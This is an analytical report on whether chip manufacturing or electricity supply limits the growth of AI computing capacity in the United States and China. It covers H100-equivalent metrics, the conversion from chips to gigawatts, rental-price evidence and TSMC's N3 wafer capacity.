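# Whether Chips or Electricity Limit the Growth of AI Computing in the United States and China

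## AI computing capacity and how it is measured

Training and running AI models takes an enormous number of simple calculations, which companies carry out on specialised chips in large data centres. AI compute is the calculating capacity of those chips. Increasing it requires both more chips and more electricity to run them, so whichever is scarcer limits how fast AI compute can grow. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of billions of dollars of announced data-centre investment as a bet that computing power will continue to matter, and lists a shortage of energy among the things that could slow AI progress before 2030.

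People in the industry disagree about whether chips or electricity are scarcer in the United States, and two executives gave opposite answers within about a week of each other in January 2026. C.C. Wei, chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's AI chips, spoke first. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said that the big cloud companies had started work on their power supply five or six years earlier and now told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". Then Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds its own data centres, told an audience in Davos that electrical power was the limiting factor. Perhaps before the end of the year, he said, "we'll be producing more chips than we can turn on", as Fortune (2026) reported. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he made an exception for China, where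 electricity supply is growing fast. Comparing the two executives' claims requires expressing chips and electricity in the same unit, and the conversion is less settled than it looks.

### From a chip design to a running data centre

An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculation. Nvidia is the largest designer of accelerators. AMD sells a competing line, Google and Amazon design accelerators (the TPU and Trainium) mostly for their own data centres, and Huawei's Ascend is the leading Chinese design. Most of these companies own no chip factories and send their designs to TSMC, which prints them onto logic wafers. Each wafer is a silicon disc that carries many copies of the die, the part that does the calculating. Huawei also got its dies from TSMC until the United States tightened its export controls.

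The logic die needs very fast memory beside it, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make by stacking memory chips. Advanced packaging (TSMC calls its version CoWoS) then joins the logic dies and memory stacks into one accelerator. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro mount the accelerators in racks with ordinary processors and network equipment.

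Several companies help produce Google's AI chips, called TPUs. According to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), Google designs a TPU's general architecture, and Broadcom, a chip designer, works out the physical layout, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. You, Somala and Edelman estimate that the die, memory, packaging and other parts of a seventh-generation TPU cost Broadcom about $5,000, and that Google pays Broadcom around $12,000 for the chip.

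The companies that build the halls are mostly hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners hold virtually all the capacity used by OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known AI developers.

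Data centres normally get electricity from the grid, through a connection that the developer must request from the local utility or grid operator. Where the wait is too long, some developers generate their own electricity. xAI, for example, used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). That is faster than the two to three years that a new chip factory takes, on Wei's figures, but 140 megawatts is small for a data centre in 2026.

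### Units for chips and units for power

Counting chips is a poor way to measure computing capacity because one AI chip can do several times the work of another. Capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents instead. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second (calculations on numbers stored in a compact, low-precision format) by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. The H100 is the reference because it was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One million seventh-generation TPUs, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The roughly 800,000 Ascend chips that You and colleagues attribute to Huawei in 2025 equal about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

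The ratio is calculated from chip specifications. A chip whose memory or network links are slow relative to its processing power will run below its peak rate in real work, and the H100-equivalent does not account for this.

Power figures are also ambiguous, and they cause more confusion, because they can cover either the chips alone or the whole data centre. Manufacturers give each chip a thermal design power, or TDP, which is roughly the most power it can draw continuously. A data centre draws far more than the combined TDP of its chips because it also has to run the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling. Two figures that Epoch AI published in January 2026 differ for this reason. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported an estimate of over 10 gigawatts for the world's AI chips, which is the rated power of the chips alone.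 Eight days later, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* listed a new finding of about 30 gigawatts, which covers the data centres they run in.

From here on, a gigawatt of compute means enough accelerators to draw one gigawatt, including the power for their servers, network and cooling. Some announcements instead quote "IT power", which includes the computing equipment but not the cooling. A site with one gigawatt of IT power may need about 1.4 gigawatts from its supplier at peak.

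### Turning chips sold into gigawatts

Epoch AI estimates how many accelerators of each type the five largest makers have sold since 2022, multiplies each number by the chip's TDP, and multiplies the sum by 2.5 to cover everything else in the facility. The total for chips sold through 2025 is about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State (31 gigawatts) and well above that of the Netherlands (19 gigawatts).

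Chip sales are hard to estimate because companies rarely publish them. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides revenue by an average price, and it can check the result against one public remark. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and its close relatives) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's revenue model gives about $126 billion for the same chips. The gap may come from rounding, or Epoch AI may have counted some server equipment as chips. The top of most of its 90% confidence intervals is about twice the bottom, and its estimates are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon.

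The 2.5 comes from one Nvidia system, the GB200 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 GPUs of the Blackwell generation. Epoch AI breaks the overhead into three parts, and Nvidia rates each of the GPUs at up to 1,200 watts, so it is possible to follow a single rack from the chip to the power line:

| What the figure covers | Multiplied by | Power per rack |
|---|---|---|
| 72 GPUs at 1,200 watts | | 86 kW |
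| plus ordinary processors, links between chips and storage inside the servers | 1.53 | 132 kW |
| plus switches between servers and management machines | 1.14 | 151 kW |
| plus cooling, lighting and losses in power distribution, at peak | 1.4 | 211 kW |

The product of the three multipliers is 2.44, which Epoch AI rounds up to 2.5, so the GPUs account for only about 40% of the building's power draw. One gigawatt supports about 4,700 of these racks, or about 340,000 GPUs. Each GPU is equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s by Nvidia's specifications, so one gigawatt supports around 850,000 H100-equivalents. A million of these GPUs have a combined TDP of 1.2 gigawatts and need a little under 3 gigawatts of supply.

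The estimate of 30 gigawatts for the stock at the end of 2025 assumes that total power is 2.5 times the 12 gigawatts used by the chips alone. A factor of 2 would lower the estimate to 24 gigawatts, and a factor of 1.5 would lower it to 18. The lowest factor is hard to defend for Nvidia's rack systems, because it allows only half as much power for everything else as for the chips, and the other parts of the server use all of that, leaving none for networking or cooling.

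A factor of 2 has better support. The notes to Epoch AI's sales database put a facility's draw at "roughly twice" the TDP of its chips. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, cites a figure that GPUs can use 50% to 60% of the energy in a hyperscale data centre, which implies a factor between 1.7 and 2. Brookings puts the servers' share at around 75% in large sites built for AI, and combining that with the factor of 1.53 for the inside of the server also gives about 2.

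The figures probably differ partly because they serve different purposes. Ritchie and Brookings describe shares of the electricity used over time, whereas the 2.5 figure describes a site with every chip at full load, when cooling also works hardest. A developer asking for a grid connection has to plan for that peak. Even so, cooling equipment varies in efficiency (Epoch AI notes a difference of up to a factor of two between air-cooled and water-cooled chillers), so a single number for the whole world is bound to be wrong for many sites. If the true figure is 2, a year's output of chips needs a fifth less power than the standard calculation implies, and any forecast power shortfall would be smaller.

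The 30 gigawatts is also the power the chips would need if they all ran at their full rating. Actual consumption is lower because few chips run at full rating all the time, and because the sales data include chips that have been delivered but not yet installed. The data also include retired chips, though sales have grown so quickly that these hardly matter.

### Why the conversion changes every year

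Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, a gigawatt of new chips provides 1.4 times as much compute as a gigawatt of chips made a year earlier, and about 2.7 times as much as a gigawatt of chips made three years earlier. If factories triple their yearly output of H100-equivalents in one year, the power needed to run a year's output rises by a factor of about 2.1 (3 divided by 1.4). Forecasts that keep the ratio of power to compute at its 2025 level will therefore overstate how much electricity the chips of 2028 require.

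Counting chips alone leaves out the increase in power draw with each new generation. An H100 has a thermal design power (TDP) of 700 watts, compared with 1,200 watts for the GPU in the GB200 rack.

The same two chips give reason for some caution about the 40% annual trend. Between the H100's first shipments in late 2022 and Blackwell's in late 2024, the rated power per H100-equivalent fell from 700 watts to about 480. That is an efficiency gain of about 45% over two years, compared with nearly 100% under the trend. Some of the improvement in newer chips comes from even more compact number formats, which a comparison of 8-bit operations misses. The 40% is an average over many chips and years, so a forecast for a particular year would be better based on the ratings of the chips that will ship then.

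Efficiency gains have not reduced total power use. The IT power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's list of findings.

### How much AI compute there is, and where

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, put the world's AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave around 20 million. The most precise estimate of power is still the 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Ostrovsky, writing in July 2026, says only that AI draws "tens of gigawatts". An earlier forecast, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) repeats, put demand from AI data centres at about 21 gigawatts in 2025. That is closer to what a factor of 2 or slightly less would give.

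Most of this compute is in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the country had about 75% of the total performance in a dataset of large AI computing clusters, with China second at 15%. The dataset includes only the clusters its compilers could identify. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents, which is 10% of the world stock if that stock is 20 million, or 13% if it is 15 million. The two methods differ too much for these lower shares to be evidence that China has lost ground.

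Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's data on chip owners to estimate China's share in gigawatts at about 11%. A country that relies on less efficient chips should have a higher share of the power than of the compute, but these estimates are too rough to show such a difference. If the 11% and the American 75% both hold for the 30 gigawatts, the United States has roughly 22 gigawatts of AI compute and China about 3.

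The Chinese estimate is less certain than the American one because some of the chips are smuggled into the country. The figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is the middle of a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Subtracting it from the 2 million total leaves about 1.3 million from legal imports and domestic production, so China's total could be from about 1.6 million to 2.9 million H100-equivalents. For the United States, a count based on chip sales could include chips located abroad, because sales and ownership records identify the buyer more reliably than the building. American cloud companies also run data centres in Europe and Asia, and the chips there draw no power from the American grid.

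## What it means for a constraint to bind

Each gigawatt of compute takes one gigawatt of chips and one gigawatt of powered sites, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. The compute that companies can add is therefore the smaller of two quantities:

compute added = min(chips available, powered sites available)

The binding constraint is the input that supports the least compute, so a little more of it raises the total. If there are chips for 20 gigawatts and sites for 25, one more gigawatt of chips adds a gigawatt of compute, but one more gigawatt of sites adds none because there are no chips to put in them.

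The one-to-one proportion applies to gigawatts but not to computing capacity, so a company short of power can still gain compute by replacing old chips with more efficient ones.

### Scarce, expensive and slow inputs

People often call something a bottleneck when they mean that it is scarce, expensive or slow to arrive. An input is scarce when buyers want more of it than sellers can supply at the current price, and several inputs can be scarce at once. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, describes prices jumping in early 2026 for memory, fibre-optic cable, data-centre space and gas turbines. The rise in turbine prices shows that developers wanted more power, but not that more power would have let anyone run more chips that year.

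An input's cost is also a poor guide to whether it limits production. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the pandemic shortage, when cars worth tens of thousands of dollars sat unfinished because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars each. One estimate put carmakers' losses at $210 billion in 2021.

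Buyers must order slow inputs early. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that a chip factory takes two to three years to build and a data centre less than one (Amazon has built one in eight months). A slow input doesn't bind if companies order enough of it in time, but if they order too little, the shortage lasts longer than it would for a faster input.

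### A two-year example

Suppose that chip production doubles from one year to the next while the supply of powered sites grows more slowly:

| Gigawatts | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | 20 | 40 |
| New powered sites | 25 | 30 |
| Sites left over from the year before | 0 | 5 |
| Compute added | 20 | 35 |
| Left over at the end of the year | 5 of sites | 5 of chips |
| Binding constraint | chips | sites |

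Sites become the binding constraint in year two even though companies build more of them than ever. Over the two years, there are chips for 60 gigawatts and sites for 55, so 55 gigawatts end up running. An extra gigawatt of chips in year one would have let a gigawatt of compute start running a year earlier, but the total at the end would still be 55. An extra gigawatt of sites in year one would have stood empty for a year and then raised the total to 56. During year one, an executive can therefore be right that chips are the bottleneck that year while an analyst is right that power limits the two-year plan.

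Surplus chips lose value faster than surplus power capacity. A powered building is still useful a year later, whereas a chip stored in a warehouse becomes less competitive as newer chips come out.

### Companies, countries and the world

The binding constraint also varies by company. CNAS points out that a company's tightest constraint depends on the contracts it has already signed. In late 2025 Microsoft still named energy as its main concern, while in early 2026 OpenAI's executives said their constraint had moved from power to chips. Whatever the situation across the industry, a company with plenty of chips but too few sites would give Microsoft's answer, and one with plenty of sites but too few chips would give OpenAI's.

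Within about a month, Elon Musk named both chips and electricity as the limit on the growth of AI computing. On 6 January 2026 he said the choice was to "hit the chip wall or make a fab" (a chip factory). Later that month, in Davos, he said the limit was electricity. On 5 February he said he had asked TSMC, Samsung and Micron to build factories faster. The three remarks are compatible if he expected a power shortage within the year and a chip shortage by the time a new factory could open.

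The binding constraint can differ between a country and the world because companies can ship chips but not grid connections. Suppose factories produce 40 gigawatts of chips in a year, American sites can take 25 gigawatts and sites elsewhere can take 20. All the chips are installed, and 5 gigawatts of sites outside the United States stay empty. Chips are then the binding constraint for the world, but power may be the binding constraint for the United States. If buyers prefer American sites, another gigawatt of capacity there would draw a gigawatt of chips from abroad, raising American compute without changing the world total. CNAS notes that executives who call chips the tightest constraint are already counting on data centres in allied countries, and that limits on exports to those countries could make powered data centres the constraint again.

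Whether chips or electricity is the binding constraint also depends on the period. Over the next year, the number of chip factories and large grid connections is nearly fixed. Over five years, companies can build more of both, so the limit depends on which supply grows more slowly. CNAS claims only that chips will probably be the limit for "at least the next year". Patel expects chip production to be the biggest bottleneck through 2030, a forecast that depends on investment as much as on technology.

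### Signs of a chip shortage and of a power shortage

Nobody can hand the industry an extra gigawatt of chips to see what happens, so analysts have to look for indirect signs.

| Sign | If chips bind | If powered sites bind |
|---|---|---|
| Rental price of old chips | Holds or rises, because owners keep every working chip in use | Falls relative to newer chips, because owners want the power for more efficient ones |
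| Idle chips | Few | Chips wait in warehouses for a site |
| Idle sites | Powered halls wait for chips | Few |
| Order books | Chipmakers turn customers away | Customers postpone chip deliveries |
| Lead times | Lengthen for chips | Lengthen for grid connections and turbines |

Idle chips are the most direct evidence of a power shortage, but there may be none if buyers foresee the shortage. If buyers in the two-year example had known that sites would run out, they would have ordered 35 gigawatts of chips in year two instead of 40. No chips would have sat idle, even though the power shortage had reduced the order. A chip shortage may likewise leave no idle sites, because a company that cannot get the chips it wants may install others. Patel says that Google has put large numbers of Nvidia GPUs into its data centres because it cannot get enough of its own TPUs made to fill them.

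Orders in early 2026 clearly suggested that chips were the binding constraint, but orders can overstate demand because customers who fear a shortage tend to order more than they need. According to press reports cited by CNAS, TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Patel says TSMC could offer Google perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026. After the pandemic, chip buyers placed the same order with several suppliers, manufacturers expanded to meet the inflated demand, and large losses followed.

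The lead time for a finished cluster doesn't show whether chips or sites are causing the wait, because a cluster needs both. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that customers were waiting until June or July for new clusters of Blackwell GPUs, and that buyers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Patel mentions that Oracle, CoreWeave, Microsoft, Amazon and Google were in some cases delivering less than they had promised because of data-centre delays. Some of the shortage that spring was therefore a shortage of sites, though he considered chips the larger problem.

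### What the price of an H100 indicates

The rental price of Nvidia's H100 has become the most quoted of these signs. An old chip normally gets cheaper to rent because a newer one does the same work for less money. Patel says that if buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027.

Instead, the price of renting an H100 rose. SemiAnalysis puts a one-year contract at $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of almost 40%. It surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and checks their answers against transactions, some of which it arranges itself. When it looked for 64 GPUs of the H100's generation, half of the providers it asked had none left. According to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a guide to Silicon Data's competing indices, the H100 price rose 10%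 between December 2025 and January 2026 and was $2.64 in late May.

High rents show that running chips are scarce, but the cause could be a shortage of either chips or powered sites. How owners use their power is better evidence of which one is short. A gigawatt can run nearly 600,000 H100s, or Blackwell GPUs with the compute of about 850,000 H100s. An owner who could easily buy new chips but could not get more power would have good reason to replace the H100s as their contracts ended. SemiAnalysis found owners renewing those contracts instead, some until 2028, at the rates customers had agreed to two or three years earlier.

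This evidence favours a chip shortage but does not prove one. Operators could also be keeping old chips because a gain of around 45% may not repay the cost of new servers, or because a hall built for H100s may not be able to cool a Blackwell rack that draws over 130 kilowatts. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised prices by more than their memory costs rose, and that some operators slowed or abandoned new clusters as a result. This also helped keep old chips in demand, and it is a problem of chip supply rather than electricity.

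H100 prices were still high in autumn 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October, up 4.6% in 30 days. The median advertised price was $3.53, but it came from only 36 listings and covers a different kind of rental. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that later that month the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using data from the price tracker Ornn, estimated that prices had risen since January by 35% for the H100 and 160% for its successor, the H200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than it had at the start of the year.

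Contract prices for Nvidia's newest chips, the B300 and GB300, then fell 10% in November, the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 reported in early December in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). It was the first monthly fall that SemiAnalysis had recorded for most contracts, and SemiAnalysis attributed it to new supply rather than weaker demand. An Nvidia programme was bringing more than 600 megawatts to the market, SpaceX, which rents out GPUs, was building up to 3 gigawatts, and new American export rules had freed about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had been renting. SpaceX had also cut its Blackwell rents for smaller customers by 20% to 35%, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. Musk, whose company benefits from higher rents, replied that only clusters under about 5,000 GPUs had become cheaper and that rents for large, well-connected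 clusters were still rising. Rental prices for the older H100 and H200 rose in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

The December account also weakens the evidence from the spring. In it, SemiAnalysis described the market for contracts under three years as nearly frozen for most of 2026, with few deals and badly distorted prices, because AI developers and hyperscalers had reserved almost all new capacity for as long as five years. The one-year H100 contract belongs to that market, so its price probably exaggerates how short of compute the whole industry was, though it does show that latecomers were desperate.

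### From packaging to power to silicon

CNAS and SemiAnalysis describe the same sequence of bottlenecks. In 2023 the limit was advanced packaging. In 2024 and 2025 it was most often power for data centres. In 2026 it became the production of memory and logic wafers, with the wafer shortage centred on TSMC's N3 process. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, called this the "silicon shortage phase" in March, and CNAS agreed in May.

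Patel explains the order by arguing that packaging plants and data centres are simpler than chip factories, so companies could expand them sooner. AI chip production kept up for a while because manufacturers shifted capacity from phones and personal computers. That capacity was running out by early 2026, when Nvidia had become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix.

The same minimum rule applies inside the chip supply chain. Chiam and colleagues say that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around its supply of N3 wafers, since extra capacity would be useless without wafers to package. CNAS also cites Epoch AI's finding that packaging and HBM, rather than logic dies, limited chip production in 2025. This is hard to reconcile with power being the main limit that year. If chipmakers were selling everything they could package, both accounts can be true only if chips without power piled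 up somewhere, or if power was short for some companies but not for the industry as a whole.

The agreement between CNAS and SemiAnalysis is also weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because CNAS takes some of its price data from SemiAnalysis and its forecast that chips will be the binding constraint in 2026 and beyond from Chiam and colleagues. CNAS also has a policy interest, since it argues that the United States should not sell advanced chips to China, and that argument is stronger if every exported chip leaves one fewer for American companies.

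### Who says that chips are scarce

CNAS's independent contribution is an appendix of 16 public statements by executives, made between October 2025 and April 2026. It is less one-sided than it first appears:

| Speakers | Dates | What they said was short | Their company's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei (TSMC) | January 2026 | TSMC's wafers, not power | Sells the wafers |
| Mehrotra and Bhatia (Micron) | December 2025 | Memory chips | Sells memory |
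| Ramachandran (Broadcom) | March 2026 | TSMC's capacity | Buys from TSMC, sells finished chips |
| Altman, Lightcap and Brockman (OpenAI) | February to April 2026 | Chips or memory; Lightcap added that it had been power in the past | Buys compute |
| Musk (xAI), twice | January and February 2026 | Chips and chip factories | Buys chips |
| Huang (Nvidia) | February 2026 | Compute, with no input named | Sells accelerators |
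| Altman (OpenAI) | November 2025 | Compute, with no input named | Buys compute |
| Hood (Microsoft), Zuckerberg and Li (Meta), Pichai (Google), Jassy (Amazon) | October 2025 to February 2026 | Capacity or supply, with no input named | Buy chips and build data centres |

Nine of the 16 statements mention chips, memory or chip factories. In the other seven, the company says only that it or its customers could use more compute than it had, which would be true whether chips or electricity were the constraint. The hyperscalers do not identify chips as the problem in any of their statements. In remarks from their second-quarter earnings calls that the investor Tunguz (2026) quotes, Pichai and Jassy repeated the complaint, and Jassy expected the shortage to continue through 2027, but neither said which input was short.

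The appendix also leaves out contrary statements. CNAS mentions Microsoft's concern about energy in its main text but not in the table, and the table includes Musk's remarks of 6 January and 5 February but omits the one he made about electricity between those dates.

Micron's statements deserve the most skepticism, because a memory maker profits directly when customers believe memory will stay scarce. Huang's remark that OpenAI and Anthropic would quadruple their revenue if they had twice the compute is close to a sales pitch. Hyperscalers benefit from telling investors that supply rather than demand limits their growth, because it justifies their spending. Broadcom's statement blames its supplier for late chips.

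Wei's incentives are harder to judge. Saying that wafers are scarce reassures investors who worry that a lack of electricity will reduce TSMC's orders. But admitting that TSMC cannot meet demand also encourages customers to try Samsung or Intel, and Wei said on the same call that he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real. OpenAI's statements are probably the most useful. As a buyer, it gains if its suppliers expand, but this applies equally to power companies and chipmakers. Altman and Lightcap also both acknowledged that the answer had changed, with Altman saying that the bottleneck "goes back and forth".

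### How an expected power shortage can reduce chip supply

The binding constraint shifts back and forth between chips and power partly because companies plan their chips and sites together. According to CNAS, a company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips because it would have nowhere to put them, and the weaker demand gives chipmakers less reason to build factories.

In the two-year example, buyers who expect only 35 gigawatts of sites in year two order 35 gigawatts of chips, and TSMC and the memory makers plan for 35 instead of 40. If developers then manage to power another 3 gigawatts of sites, there are no chips for them. A developer can often correct a pessimistic forecast about power within a year, for example by installing gas turbines, but a chipmaker that has postponed a factory needs two or three years to recover.

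CNAS gives no case in which this has demonstrably happened. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and CNAS treats the decline as a direct cause of the 2026 shortage. But it explains the decline by chipmakers' memory of the overbuilding that followed the pandemic and by memory makers' losses. The closest documented example is Google, which by Patel's account raised its orders late in 2025 and found TSMC sold out. Google had underestimated demand for its AI products, not the supply of electricity.

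Nvidia's behaviour suggests that the link also works in the other direction. Patel says Jensen Huang could see how many data centres were under construction and committed to chip capacity well before Google and Amazon did. If so, a visible increase in powered sites leads to more chip orders, and a forecast that treats chip output and power supply as independent will tend to exaggerate the gap between them.

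## How many AI chips the factories can make

CNAS estimates that chip factories take two to four years or more to build. The number of AI chips TSMC can make in 2026 therefore depends mostly on decisions it made between 2022 and 2024, when it had much less reason to expect so many orders. For the next few years, output can grow only as fast as new factory halls are built. Later in the decade, the limit may be how fast lithography machines can be built.

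### From blank wafer to finished accelerator

Over thousands of steps, machines deposit thin layers of material on a blank logic wafer and etch parts of them away. To mark the parts to remove, a machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine shines light onto it through a mask, which works like a stencil. An N3 wafer needs about 70 masks, Patel says, and about 20 of them have patterns so fine that TSMC prints them with EUV lithography. Lithography makes up about 30% of the cost of an advanced logic chip.

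An EUV machine exposes a rectangle of 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, so no die can be larger than that. Each layer has to line up with the one below it to within about 3 nanometres. The manufacturer then cuts the finished wafer into dies and sends them for packaging.

Factories process wafers in cleanrooms, which are kept nearly free of dust because one speck can ruin a chip. TSMC cannot install more machines until it has cleanroom space for them. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues gave this lack of space as the reason TSMC could not start more N3 wafers, and they expected the company to fall short of demand for another two years. Supplying an EUV machine also takes many months, because ASML assembles it in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies the pieces to the customer on many planes and puts it together again.

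Customers cannot quickly move their designs to another manufacturer either. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said it takes about five years to learn a process, make test chips, prepare the capacity and reach full production. He was answering a question about competition from Samsung and Intel, so he had reason to stress the difficulty. Samsung has still won some business, including part of the production of two Tesla chips that TSMC also makes.

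### The shortage of N3 wafers

N3 became scarce because almost every AI chip designer moved to it at about the same time. Nvidia's Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, Google's seventh- and eighth-generation TPUs, and Amazon's Trainium3 all use it. Many of the processors and network chips that sit beside the accelerators use it too. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026, with most of the rest going to phones and personal computers. They expect AI's share to reach 86% in 2027.

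Their figures also give a rough estimate of how many gigawatts of AI chips TSMC can make on N3. They estimate that smartphone chips will use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. If that is no more than 40% of the total, TSMC will make at least 1.1 million N3 wafers, of which about 650,000 will go to AI. Patel says that a gigawatt of Rubin needs about 55,000 N3 wafers, so 650,000 would be enough for about 12 gigawatts. Google's and Amazon's chips will need somewhat different numbers of wafers per gigawatt. The estimate also leaves out Blackwell, which TSMC makes on an older process and which Chiam and colleagues expect to outsell Rubin in 2026.

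TSMC could make more AI chips by giving them wafers it had set aside for phones. Phone makers placed their 2026 orders expecting sales to grow slightly, but rising memory prices have made phones more expensive, and by March SemiAnalysis saw signs that sales would instead fall by more than 10%. Chiam and colleagues calculated what the freed wafers could produce:

| Share of smartphone N3 wafers moved to AI in 2026 | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra seventh-generation TPUs |
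|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | about 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

Even the larger shift adds only about 2 gigawatts at 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. The extra GPUs would also need memory and packaging, which are also scarce.

TSMC also has little N3 capacity left to shift to AI. Raising AI's share of N3 from 60% to 86% gives AI 43% more wafers without any new factory, but giving it the remaining 14% would add only another 16%. CNAS estimates that AI compute production more than triples each year, and better chip designs can make up only part of the difference. Phones are moving to TSMC's newer two-nanometre process, N2, which frees some N3 capacity. But AI accelerators will move to N2 too, and CNAS reports that customers have already booked N2 capacity through 2028.

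TSMC is also getting more N3 wafers out of its existing buildings. It runs N3 lines above their planned capacity, partly by delaying maintenance, and moves some production steps to other factories. It is also converting five-nanometre machines to N3, but this reduces the capacity for five-nanometre wafers. Blackwell uses a version of the five-nanometre process, and each gigawatt of Rubin still needs about 6,000 five-nanometre wafers.

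### Why TSMC invested cautiously

TSMC's capital spending did not pass its 2022 peak until 2025. TSMC had reason to be cautious, both because of the memory of overbuilding after the pandemic and because its N3 process had spare capacity until shortly before the shortage. The first version of N3 had manufacturing defects and cost too much for the improvement it offered. According to CNAS, TSMC was using only about 70% of its N3 capacity in early 2025, so a new N3 factory would have been hard to justify. By late 2025 the lines were nearly full.

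TSMC's normal practice made this worse. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that the company historically adds no capacity to a process once it has reached its target, and reserves its land in Taiwan for its newest process. At the October 2026 call, the company said that its total capacity had usually grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, according to 박's report for the Korean news site iNews24, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (2026). That rate suits phones and PCs but is far too slow for a product whose output triples.

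TSMC has also favored customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, reserving capacity for them even at lower prices. Patel says it preferred making Amazon's Graviton, an ordinary processor, to making Amazon's AI chip, Trainium, because it considered the market for processors more stable. Nvidia overcame this caution by placing early orders that it could not cancel.

TSMC's caution protects it if AI demand collapses, because its customers could stop ordering while it would still own the factories. The same caution leads TSMC to adjust its customers' forecasts downwards. Wei told analysts in July that he believed every customer was telling the truth about what it needed, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Each customer may plan to win a large share of the AI market, but they cannot all succeed.

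### What TSMC is building now

TSMC spent $40.9 billion on factories and equipment in 2025, according to LongPort. In January 2026 it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year, and in July it raised the plan to $60 billion to $64 billion. Advanced processes get 70% to 80% of the money. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, attributed the increase to rising demand and higher prices for chipmaking machines, so it overstates the growth in capacity.

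TSMC kept its spending plan unchanged in October, after spending $40.64 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To reach even $60 billion, it would have to spend $19.4 billion in the last quarter, 40% more than in the third. A shortfall would probably be due to late buildings or machines rather than a lack of money, since the company held $110 billion in cash and securities at the end of June.

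TSMC has given no figure for 2027. Writing for 华尔街见闻, 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, cites an average forecast of $75 billion among analysts, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. TSMC is trying to build and equip about 20 factories at once, compared with the four or five it used to have under construction, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Four of them will add N3 capacity:

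| New N3 factory | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further factory announced in October 2026 | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

None of these factories will produce chips for sale in 2026, and one that starts in the middle of 2027 will contribute little that year because output builds up gradually. Most of the new N3 supply will therefore arrive in 2028. N2 output is growing faster. It should double in 2027, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), although phones will take much of it.

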